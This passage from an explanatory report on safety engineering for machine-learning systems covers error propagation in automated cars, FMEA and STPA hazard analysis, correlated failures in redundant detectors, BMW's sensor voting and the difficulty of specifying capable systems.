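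Machine learning makes such interactions harder to control. Engineers could read the rule that connected MCAS to its sensor and work out what a false reading would do, which is harder with a neural network. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts learned models with conventional software modules, which engineers can improve separately as long as each module keeps to its specification. Engineers can rarely do this with learned models because the models have no explicit specification. An engineer who connects two learned models may know their average accuracy but not which errors one will pass to the other.

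### Errors passed down a chain

Most automated cars have separate stages for perception, prediction, planning and control, as Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*. Information is often lost between stages. Suppose a perception model rates an object as 55% likely to be a bicycle and 45% likely to be a pedestrian. If it passes on only the label "bicycle", the prediction model's input doesn't show that a pedestrian was almost as likely.

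A later stage can also be unsafe even when its own calculation is correct. The planner that Shah and colleagues built keeps the car out of a region around each predicted vehicle position, and the size of that region depends on the prediction model's uncertainty estimate. In a simple case where errors follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in every direction, the region needs a radius of about 2.45 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of containing the other vehicle's centre. If the prediction model's estimate is half the true standard deviation, the planner will draw a circle with half the necessary radius, which has only a 53% chance of containing the centre.

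Shah and colleagues compared two prediction models with nearly the same design, only one of which received the probabilities of different object classes. On data that included these probabilities, that model predicted movement over three seconds more accurately, with an average error of 0.63 metres against 0.72 (counting only the best of five predictions). In a driving simulation, the planner drove smoothly with that model but swerved sharply in response to the other model's poorly calibrated predictions. However, the simulation's data did not include class probabilities, so this result is weak evidence that passing them on caused the smoother driving.

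Control engineers can analyse a controller's stability more easily when its inputs follow a known mathematical model, but a neural network that processes street images does not provide one. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) therefore models the network's errors instead of the network itself, representing perception as the true state of the world plus an error. It concentrates on missed objects and noisy measurements. This makes the analysis manageable, but its conclusions depend on whether the assumed errors resemble those on the road.

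Some developers combine stages to avoid losing information between them. *UniTeD* (2026) presents a model that refines its perception and driving plan together, so that each can correct the other, and reports that errors propagate less. However, combining stages makes safety assurance harder, because separate stages are easier to design and test. A combined model may also fail to use the information it has. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) tested methods that integrate prediction with planning and found that they generally failed to use predictions effectively, however accurate the predictions were.

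### Entanglement

Components can also affect one another in ways that only appear when someone changes them. A learned model combines many inputs, and the weight it gives to one depends on the others. If engineers add or remove an input, or change its distribution, the model may use all the other inputs differently after retraining. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), an influential early account of this problem, called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The name exaggerates, since some changes have negligible effects, but engineers often cannot tell in advance which ones.

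Systems built from several models have the same problem on a larger scale. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examined software that writes captions for photographs. One model listed the objects in a picture, and another turned the list into sentences. In one example, the first model wrongly listed a blender, though with a low score, and the second wrote an implausible sentence that mentioned it. Both models were partly responsible, so it was unclear which one engineers should fix. The study also found that correcting one component's output did not always improve the final caption.

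Wu and colleagues show that retraining the later models may not solve this. They define a "self-defeating improvement" as a change that makes one model more accurate but makes a model that depends on it less accurate, even after engineers retrain the second model. They demonstrate the effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians by estimating distances from pairs of images.

Components that work as designed can cause an accident together when an improved model duplicates information the system already had. For example, a system might have two pedestrian detectors with independent errors, one missing 6% of pedestrians and the other 4%, so that both miss only 0.24%. Engineers then replace the weaker detector with one that also misses 4%, but it misses exactly the same people as the existing detector. The new detector has a lower miss rate than the one it replaced, yet the share of pedestrians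 that both detectors miss rises from 0.24% to 4%. Retraining a later model that relies on these detectors' outputs cannot recover a pedestrian missing from both.

A later model may also be too simple to use the improved output, or have too little training data to learn how. In other cases the two models need different things. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that gets better at separating cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A second model that uses those representations to identify dog breeds would then get worse.

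Because of entanglement, a safety case can't rely on evidence about one component alone to show that the whole system is safer. If a test shows that a new pedestrian detector misses fewer people, the manufacturer still needs to test the complete system before claiming that the car is safer.

### Feedback

Errors pass from earlier components to later ones, and they also affect the earlier components' next inputs, because the car's actions change the scene it must interpret. A car that brakes late, for example, will be closer to the pedestrian in the next camera image and have fewer ways to avoid a collision.

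Open-loop testing, a common way to test driving software, hides this effect. The software receives recorded data and proposes an action at each step, but the test returns the car to its recorded position before the next step. Shah and colleagues point out that this prevents the consequences of a bad decision from building up. Suppose the software steers the car two centimetres too far left at every step. In an open-loop test, the error is always two centimetres. Closed-loop testing would reveal the problem because the simulated car goes where the software sends it. After 150 steps with no correction, the car would be three metres too far left, in another lane.

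*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* notes that software that predicts everyone else's movements before planning its own has limited ability to respond to other road users or influence them. A car trying to join a busy road might predict that no gap will appear and keep waiting, even though another driver would have made room if the car had started to move. If the car does move, that driver needs to understand what it is doing.

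Feedback can also work slowly, through training data. Sculley and colleagues list "hidden feedback loops" among the risks of machine learning, in which a system influences the data that it or another system later learns from. If a fleet's cars avoid narrow streets because their planner handles them poorly, the fleet will collect few images of those streets. The next perception model may then perform worse there, making the planner more likely to avoid them, even though each component is working as designed.

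### A hydrogen-fuelling system

People are part of these loops even when an AI tool only gives advice. *The Missing Variable* examines a design for supplying ships with liquid hydrogen. The case is hypothetical but resembles tools that industrial plants could plausibly adopt. An AI model predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds and warns operators in a control room. They can then activate safety barriers before the gas reaches that concentration and triggers a costly automatic emergency shutdown.

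The study compares a basic version of this system with one that has two added safeguards, a monitor for the AI model and a check on its input data. In a conventional risk calculation, these safeguards mainly reduce the number of missed warnings, so the system appears safer. The calculation does not directly include how operators respond. Poorly trained operators can become complacent when a tool is highly reliable, and an organisation that values speed over safety may make this worse.

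For example, operators who are used to early warnings might stop checking the gas readings themselves and assume that nothing is leaking when the tool gives no warning. They might also be unsure what to do if the tool predicts a leak but the new monitor marks the prediction as unreliable. The automatic shutdown gives this design an advantage over the Tempe car, because it can still trigger when neither the AI model nor the operators detect the danger. That advantage would disappear if the plant disabled the shutdown to avoid interruptions, or if the shutdown relied on the same faulty gas sensor as the AI model.

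## How can hazards that arise between components be found and measured?

A conventional risk calculation for the hydrogen plant overlooks complacent operators because complacency is not a failure of any part. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that engineers have used for decades, has the same limitation. Engineers list the parts of a system, write down the ways each part could fail, and work out what each failure would do to the whole. For automatic emergency braking, a few lines of the analysis might look like this:

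| Part | How it could fail | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Sends no signal | Braking never starts |
| Pedestrian detector | Misses a pedestrian | Braking never starts |
| Pedestrian detector | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | The car brakes hard for nothing |
| Brake actuator | Responds slowly | The car stops too late |

Parts do break, and a list like this helps engineers decide where they need a better sensor or a backup. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) describes the reasoning behind it, which is that the whole system should fail less often if its parts fail less often or their failures do less damage.

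That reasoning doesn't help when the parts work as designed. Uber's designers wrote a rule that discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. Because the software was following its design, the list would not include this rule as a failure. It would include a wrong label, but an engineer looking only at the classifier might expect the next image to correct the label and rate the effect as minor. The list also covers only the car, so it omits the lorry close behind and the manager who decides that one operator per test car is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many system failures to boundaries that engineers drew too narrowly.

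### An STPA of automatic braking

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Leveson's work, goes in the opposite direction, with analysts starting from the accidents they want to prevent and working down towards the parts. They treat safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen because a person, computer or organisation gives a process the wrong command, or the right one at the wrong time. An example is a car that has a braking system like SMIRK's but drives on public roads with other traffic.

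**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable. Here they might choose the death or injury of a pedestrian, and the death or injury of someone in this car or a vehicle behind it. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H1: the car is too close to a pedestrian in its path to stop at its current speed.
- H2: the car is slowing more sharply than the traffic behind it can.

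Jatho and colleagues found it easy to generate very long lists of hazards. They advise analysts to go into only as much detail as they need to work out how to control the hazards.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls the car and what information each controller receives. The braking software can apply or release the brakes. It receives distances from the radar, the car's speed, and the learned detector's estimate of where pedestrians are. If that estimate is wrong, the software can follow its rules perfectly and still give a dangerous command. The driver also controls the brakes. The manufacturer controls the software through updates and the driver through instructions, and receives feedback such as complaints about ghost braking.

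**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then take each command and go through four ways it could be unsafe. For the command to brake at full force, the result might be:

| Problem with the command | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not give it | A pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking | H1 |
| The software gives it | The road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind | H2 |
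| The timing or order is wrong | The software brakes when the car can no longer stop in time | H1 |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brakes while a pedestrian is still in front of the moving car | H1 |

Finally, the analysts identify causal scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the software might release the brakes too soon because of a gap in the training data. SMIRK's data requirements cover pedestrians between 10 and 100 metres away, so a detector trained to those requirements might stop recognising a person five metres away who fills most of the image. If the software releases the brakes whenever the detector stops reporting a pedestrian, the car rolls on towards the person, even though the detector and the software both meet their specifications. The software might also release the brakes because the sudden braking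 startles the driver into pressing the accelerator, which the software treats as a decision to override it.

The first scenario leads to a new safety requirement: once full braking has begun, the car must keep braking until it stops or the driver deliberately intervenes. Jatho and colleagues point out that such requirements leave the choice of solution open. Engineers could change the braking software, retrain the detector on closer images, or do both. The requirement also makes H2 worse, because a car that has braked for a phantom pedestrian will now keep braking until it stops. Engineers can see this conflict because the analysis covers both hazards.

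The last step is harder for a learned component because it has no written rule to examine. In *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by treating the development team as another controller, whose commands include choosing the data and the training objective. They found it was not useful to ask whether such a choice came too early or too late, and they replaced the question about duration with one about quantity. In the braking example, collecting too few images of people at close range would be an unsafe control action by the development team.

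### What STPA found in a drug-monitoring system

Jatho and colleagues tested the method on a risk score that doctors and pharmacists consult before supplying opioids and certain other drugs. A machine-learning model calculates the score from data such as a patient's prescriptions and medical history. At least 27 of 51 US jurisdictions (the states and Washington, D.C.) used such a score as a major part of their monitoring programmes.

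The team consisted of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to the scoring software or its data, so they worked from user manuals, legal requirements and published research. In two weeks they listed about 30 possible losses, grouped them into five types and identified 10 hazards. They modelled seven main control loops and analysed two of them, finding 13 unsafe control actions.

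Their most important finding, from the first steps, was that the states' goal and the model's training objective can conflict. States had adopted the scores largely to reduce overdoses and opioid addiction, but the model was trained to reduce drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. If a pharmacist refuses a prescription because of a high score, a patient in severe pain may turn to illegal drugs, which are more dangerous. The programmes also track the average score of each doctor's patients, which gives doctors a reason to drop high-scoring patients regardless of need. Nationally, opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes while overdose deaths rose. Jatho and colleagues consider these trends consistent with their concern, but the trends cannot show that the scores caused any deaths.

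The 2023 paper adds error rates from Angela Kilby, a researcher who had rebuilt a similar model. Of the 1% of patients with the highest scores, only 11% were correctly flagged, and they made up 37% of all the patients the score was meant to find. In a population of 100,000, the score would flag 1,000 people, 890 of them wrongly, and miss about 190 it was meant to find. A conventional evaluation would also report these errors, but the STPA adds their consequences, such as a wrongly flagged patient losing their doctor.

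The study is weaker evidence that STPA can find hazards nobody knows about, although Bloomfield and Rushby cite it as having found previously unrecognised ones. Jatho and colleagues chose a system with known problems, and they acknowledge that other researchers had already noticed the mismatch between the model's objective and the programmes' goal. They argue that STPA led them to the issue almost immediately, whereas the earlier discovery took substantial research, but they had read some of that research and so may have known what to look for.

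The counts also do not show how much STPA adds to older methods. In a second case, a face recognition system for police investigations, Jatho and colleagues found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions, but they did not apply FMEA to either system for comparison. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied both methods to an image generator used by professional artists, but did not complete either analysis. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) introduced both methods to machine-learning practitioners and concluded that they usefully structure the search for social and ethical risks. This finding concerns how people might use the methods and does not establish how many accidents either would prevent.

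According to Jatho and colleagues, STPA also depends heavily on who takes part, more than conventional analysis does. The analysis can take participants a lot of time. For *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to complete two analyses of experimental software that learns to dose insulin. A company could reasonably use FMEA for broken parts and reserve STPA for control loops where a wrong command could kill someone.

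### Why component scores do not add up to system safety

STPA can show how a dangerous command might arise, but not how often. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns against the habit of estimating this by multiplying together each component's measured failure rate. Organisations multiply several small probabilities, get a tiny result, and then ignore the risk.

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either one detects someone. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or once in a million. But suppose 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as low sun. Those shared misses alone happen 0.05 × 0.001 of the time, or once in 20,000. The pair then misses about fifty times as many pedestrians as it would if the misses were independent, even though each detector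 still misses only 1 in 1,000.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If each detector misses with a small probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the probability that both miss is approximately *ρp* + *p*². The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same people. When misses are rare, it is roughly the share of misses with a common cause. For two detectors that each miss 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

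| Correlation between misses | Both detectors miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times worse |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times worse |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | About 600 times worse |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times worse |

The formula also implies that engineers should focus on eliminating shared causes of misses. Halving both detectors' miss rates makes a joint miss four times rarer if the detectors are independent, but only about twice as rare if the correlation is 0.05. In the correlated case, eliminating the shared cause would make a joint miss about fifty times rarer.

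Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired neural networks that classified small images. When two networks had the same design and training data, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.73 for photographs. Giving them different designs made almost no difference. Training them on separate data reduced the correlations more, but only to 0.58 for letters and about 0.65 for photographs. At a correlation of 0.58, two networks that each misread about 10% of letters would both be wrong on about 6.5% of them, compared with 1.1% if their errors were independent.

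The errors were most strongly correlated when the networks were most confident. The correlation was close to 1 for the letters both networks were surest about, even with separate training data, and about 0.27 for the letters they were least sure about. A safeguard that relies on the networks disagreeing would therefore be least useful for confident mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks specifically to make different errors, which could reduce the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate.

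These were simple networks and small academic datasets, so the exact correlations may not apply to a modern car. Using different sensors should also reduce the correlation, but the researchers did not test physically different ones such as cameras and radar. They imitated them by showing networks the same three-dimensional digit from different directions. The correlation fell further, though not enough to justify treating the networks as independent.

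Engineers would need a lot of data to prove that the correlation is low enough to ignore. For the two detectors above, it would have to be around 0.001 or less for the pair to perform almost as well as calculated by multiplication. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating this would take roughly three million trials, about as many as testing the pair directly. Redundancy may still make the car safer, but it saves much less testing if engineers have to prove independence from test results alone.

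### BMW's two-out-of-three vote

BMW used redundancy in this way to reduce the testing needed for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety argument that supported the system's release and regulatory approval. The numbers in its examples illustrate the method and are not measurements of the car.

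In a simplified version of the design, a camera, a radar and a lidar each feed a separate chain of software. Each chain tracks objects and requests emergency braking if an object comes too close, and the car brakes if at least two chains request it. One sensor can therefore miss an object without preventing the car from braking, and one false detection can't cause ghost braking on its own.

Suppose engineers observe 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 attempts may still miss occasionally, so Werling and colleagues add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters. This gives estimated miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote fails if at least two sensors miss, and if their misses are independent, the probability of this is:

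*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about 1 in 91,000. If engineers tested only the whole car, without using what they know about its components, they would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. The design cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100, and the reduction can be larger for stricter targets. In another example, the car must avoid a vehicle that partly blocks its lane, with a permitted failure probability of 1 in 2 million. Testing the whole car would take about two million successful trials, but drivers encounter this situation only about once every 50 hours.

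The saving in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a shared cause makes two of the sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. The vote would then fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts, but the 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such shared miss. The test data could therefore look the same whether the claimed failure rate was right or ten times too low.

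Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both miss stationary objects for the same reason, because the software sometimes fails to separate them from the background. Rain is another shared cause, since it shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. In response, BMW used different types of sensor, trained their software on separate datasets, and looked for conditions that affect several parts at once. On a test track, engineers vary conditions such as speed, rain and the angle of the other vehicle, measure how each affects detection, and include the important ones in a simulation of the whole car. They also measure performance separately for each dangerous situation, so the miss rate for a stationary vehicle comes from tests with stationary vehicles.

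In their example of the partly blocked lane, the first simulation gave a risk of injury about ten times the risk allowed for the entire system. Speed was the main reason, because at higher speeds all three sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed more distance to stop. The blocking vehicle was usually trying to leave a queue in the next lane, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic in that lane, instead of adding a fourth sensor.

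This approach is much better than assuming independence and multiplying, because it lets engineers measure known shared causes. It can't measure a shared cause that nobody has thought of, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that failures are too rare to give good estimates of the remaining dependence. The factor of 100 should be read as what a design with nearly independent channels could save. A manufacturer that claims it should have to explain why its channels are independent enough.

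### Are such accidents inevitable?

Redundancy is also central to an older dispute about whether accidents in complex systems can be prevented. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), divide Perrow's argument that such accidents are inevitable into two claims. The first is that systems with high interactive complexity and tight coupling are more prone to accidents, because small failures combine and spread before operators can understand them. The second is that attempts to make these systems safer add complexity, which creates new ways for them to fail. If both claims are true, accidents are a normal feature of such systems. Perrow concluded that society should not build systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

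Leveson and colleagues agree that complexity and coupling increase risk, but they dispute Perrow's classification of whole industries. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airlines have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing at the safer end, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by its accident rate, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and colleagues would classify individual designs instead, since two nuclear plants can differ greatly in how tightly their parts depend on each other.

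Accident records alone may not show whether safeguards work. The history of nuclear weapons includes many near misses, which could mean either that the safeguards work or that the world has been lucky.

On the second claim, the two sides agree that redundancy can contribute to accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a backup for the rubber seal that failed in 1986, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail. The backup had also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

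But Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow overlooked the alternatives. Engineers can replace a dangerous material, loosen the coupling between parts, or remove unnecessary functions, and these changes often make a system simpler. Engineers also don't need to predict every possible accident to make them. As Dulac and colleagues put it, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. Likewise, the speed limit in BMW's example gives the car more time to stop, no matter which sensor detects the obstacle late.

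This is a good answer to the claim that every safety measure makes things worse, but it doesn't show that engineers can prevent every accident. Part of the disagreement is about what "inevitable" means. Perrow could be right that the probability of an accident never reaches zero, while Leveson and colleagues are right that it can become very low. Whether it is low enough isn't only an engineering question, because it depends on how bad the accident would be and what people gain from the system.

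*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that in disasters such as *Challenger*, Chernobyl and Bhopal, people knew about the hazards beforehand but organisations failed to act, for social, political and economic reasons. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's seals were a risk. Hospitals and regulators discounted early reports about the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed and injured several patients in the 1980s.

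The paper also draws on Perrow and argues in one passage that designers would probably have changed a system if they had foreseen how it could fail. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hazards were well known, unless people knew about a hazard without knowing the exact sequence that would turn it into a disaster. Hindsight also makes the important warning easier to pick out. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing flights despite a problem that engineers had not fully resolved. People could therefore know about the seals without knowing that they mattered more than thousands of other concerns.

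The Tempe crash supports both explanations. Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks and that its operators used their phones, so more hazard analysis would have achieved little unless someone had the authority to act on it. The hazard from unstable labels and discarded tracking history was harder to see, because each piece of software worked according to its own rules and an engineer had to consider the two together.

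## Why is a more capable machine harder to specify?

Uber's engineers had not written a goal in their prediction software for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers leave more gaps like this when a machine has a wider task, because they have to define safe behaviour in many more situations.

A system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway has few duties. It has to stay between the lines, keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and slow down or hand control to the driver when it can't do either. A car that drives itself through a city also has to turn across oncoming traffic, make way for ambulances, obey a police officer's hand signals, and judge whether someone at the kerb is about to step out.

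The requirements also start to conflict. On a narrow street, a car can't keep to its lane and also leave a wide gap when it passes a cyclist, so engineers have to decide which requirement takes priority. Three requirements form 3 pairs that could conflict, but 40 form 780, and someone has to check them even though most will be harmless.

SMIRK needed only one top-level rule, which was to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. Its tests drew on 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, speed, distance and angle. Adding five more conditions with four values each, such as the weather or the traffic behind, would raise the number to about 2.5 million. Full braking would be wrong in many of the new combinations, so the single rule would no longer be enough.

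Medical software has the same problem. If a program measures a tumour on a scan, a radiologist can check the result by measuring the same tumour. A program that proposes a treatment has to consider the patient's other illnesses, their current drugs and what they want from treatment. Two good doctors may disagree, so engineers have no single correct output to specify.

### Eight dimensions of capability

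"Capability" covers several properties. The usual scales for automated cars and ships mostly rank systems by how little they need a human operator. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions.

The table shows their scores for two pairs of systems. The first pair comes from an imagined maker of driving components. Its emergency brake applies mostly hand-written rules to learned detections, while its junction component handles roundabouts, four-way stops and shared spaces without signals. The second pair consists of two versions of CLARA, software that phones patients, for example to check for complications after surgery. The simplest version follows a script and flags patients who need a human follow-up. The most advanced uses several language-model agents and can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine, with a clinician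 signing off where regulation requires it.

| Dimension | What it measures | Emergency brake | Junction driving | Scripted caller | Advanced caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How little of the behaviour engineers wrote as explicit rules | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | How well it copes with uncertainty and change | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | How many types of task it performs | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
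| Depth | How many steps a task involves, and how complex they are | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Environmental diversity | How many kinds of thing surround it and interact | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Environmental dynamism | How often, how fast and how much the surroundings change | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Independence from intervention | How rarely a person has to step in | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Independence from oversight | How rarely a person has to monitor it | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

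The scores for breadth, depth and the two environmental dimensions measure how much there is to specify, and the underspecification score measures how much of it engineers have left to the model. Porter and colleagues say they may do this to save time and money, because there are many acceptable ways to do the job, or because nobody can describe the job unambiguously. The last reason is common when the job relies on skills people can't fully explain, such as telling from posture that a pedestrian is about to cross.

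The junction component scores 5 on five dimensions but only 1 and 0 on the two for independence. It needs frequent intervention and constant monitoring, so its developers rely on a person to cover whatever they have not specified or tested. A single scale of autonomy would rank it below the emergency brake without showing why.

The scores depend on judgement. The second version of CLARA relies on one language model with minimal rules and scores 2 for underspecification. The third adds an explicit rule-based backbone and scores 3, although adding rules seems like it should lower the score. Sixteen people tried the framework and nearly all found it useful, but the evaluation did not measure whether separate teams would give the same system the same scores. Porter and colleagues also warn that a higher score does not mean a better system.

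### The semantic gap

As a machine's task gets broader, the semantic gap, which is the difference between what people intend and what they have specified, tends to grow. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) write that this gap arises when the normal conditions for completely specifying a system's intended function are missing.

The transfer of decisions from people to machines may be the hardest of the gap's causes to deal with. Suppose a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid white line. A human driver waits until the way is clear, then crosses the line, and few people would object. The people who write traffic rules can leave such cases open because they assume a sensible person will interpret the rules. When the car makes the decision, engineers have to write down when it may cross the line, or train it on examples and hope it generalises from them correctly.

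Narrow systems have a semantic gap too. The software in the Airbus that crashed at Warsaw had a faulty definition of one phrase, "on the ground", which engineers could fix once they understood the problem. City driving depends on many such phrases, including "safe distance", "about to cross" and "blocking the road", and their meanings change with the situation.

### Two kinds of insufficiency

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, distinguishes two causes. A specification insufficiency is a gap or mistake in the specification, so a system can meet the specification and still be dangerous. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the system can technically do, such as detecting people in low sun. In Uber's software, the missing goal for crossing the road was a specification insufficiency, and the unstable classification of the woman and her bicycle was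 a performance insufficiency.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better network or camera might reduce the share of upright pedestrians that SMIRK misses. But SMIRK's requirements leave out people lying on the road, and neither improvement would help with them until someone notices the omission.

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adapts a diagram by Burton and Herd to show what a manufacturer must argue for a learned component: that it has defined the task and the possible inputs well enough, that its datasets cover them, and that the model performs well enough. Good model performance can't make up for an inadequate definition. If a company left wheelchair users out of its definition of a pedestrian, its detector could find 99.9% of the pedestrians in the test data and still miss most people in wheelchairs.

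### Why training data is an incomplete specification

The boundary between specification and performance is blurred for a learned component because its specification is a set of training examples, which can never cover every possible input. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, so engineers rely on the model to treat unfamiliar images like similar ones in the training data.

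The model may treat inputs as similar for reasons the engineers did not intend. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, though they cite no study for this example. Suppose engineers have 1,000 photographs, half of bears in snow and half of dogs on grass. A model that recognises bears and a model that recognises snow would both classify every photograph correctly, and both would score 100% on test photographs from the same collection. Nothing in the data distinguishes the rule the engineers want from the other one, and snow may be easier to learn.

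A pedestrian detector could fail in the same way if most people in its training images were standing on crosswalks. Engineers can add images of people elsewhere on the road, or alter the backgrounds of test images and see whether the detector's output changes. These measures work best against shortcuts they already suspect.

Training also favours common cases because it minimises average error, and getting rare cases right barely reduces that average. If 1 image in 10,000 shows someone lying on the road, a model that misses all of them loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The National Academies suggest dividing the design domain into a catalogue of scenarios, with separate data and accuracy targets for each, so that good results in common scenarios can't hide bad results in rare ones. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and comparing the results.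 Agreement would be reassuring, although engineers with similar training might all overlook the same thing.

### Open worlds

A catalogue of scenarios for public roads can never be complete. The National Academies call such places open worlds, where a system will meet new kinds of objects and events even inside its design domain. A car designed for city streets in daylight will eventually meet a type of vehicle that didn't exist when its makers collected the data. The car therefore has to recognise when something is new and respond cautiously, and its makers need a way to collect new data and retrain it.

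Detecting novelty is difficult because a network tends to represent only what its training task requires. If outlines are enough to tell lorries from cars, the network may not represent what the lorries are carrying. A lorry with a loose load might then produce nearly the same internal values as any other lorry, and a novelty detector that compares those values would not flag it. The detector is also hard to test, because engineers can only test it on novelties they have thought of.

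The car also has to detect when it has left its design domain. It can check some conditions, such as the type of road, with satellite positioning and a map. For fog or rain it may have to use a camera and another learned component, which also makes errors. Suppose a car is allowed to drive itself only in clear weather, and 100 of its 10,000 hours on the road are foggy. A detector that recognises 95% of foggy hours and wrongly reports fog in 1% of clear hours would leave the car driving itself in fog for 5 hours. It would also interrupt self-driving in 99 clear hours, slightly more than the 95 foggy hours it detected. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce the hours of self-driving in fog but increase the interruptions in clear weather.

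Errors by the fog detector and the pedestrian detector may also coincide. A thin fog that is hard to see in a camera image could still hide a distant pedestrian, so the car may fail to recognise that it is at the edge of its design domain just when it is likely to miss a pedestrian. A partial remedy is for the car to respond directly to its uncertainty, for example by slowing down when it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. This gives the camera more time and shortens the stopping distance.

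Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers at Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and the chipmaker Infineon, argue that this uncertainty is not specific to AI. A city-driving system with only hand-written rules would also meet situations its designers had not foreseen. They say AI adds other problems, namely the opacity of large networks and the question of whether datasets are sufficient. Replacing a neural network with ordinary code would indeed not remove the semantic gap. But in practice the gap and the problems AI adds occur together. Engineers could never write adequate rules for city driving, which long kept such machines off the road, and machine learning lets a company build one without first writing the specification.

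### End-to-end driving models

When a driving system has separate stages, engineers can set requirements at the boundaries between them. SMIRK's detector, for example, must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. Engineers can check this by comparing the detections it passes to the braking software with the people who were actually there.

An end-to-end model learns the whole mapping from sensor data to driving commands. In its simplest form, a network turns camera images directly into steering commands and produces no list of pedestrians for anyone to check. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, the network's outputs don't show whether it missed the person or mispredicted where they were going. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path for the pedestrian at each moment.

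Developers have good reasons for merging the stages anyway. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares the two designs. Separate modules have clear objectives and failures that are easier to interpret, but the objectives may not match what the car needs. A standard detection score, for example, might count a pedestrian behind a fence the same as one stepping off the kerb. Merging the stages also avoids losing information between them, and end-to-end training optimises the whole system for the final driving decision.

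It also makes the training data an even larger part of the specification. Many of these models learn by imitating human drivers, and the same camera image at a junction may come before a left turn in one recording and a right turn in another, so the images alone don't specify which way to go. Developers solved this problem by giving the model a navigation command as an extra input. A harder problem is that human drivers rarely get into bad positions, so a model that drifts out of its lane may have few examples of how to recover.

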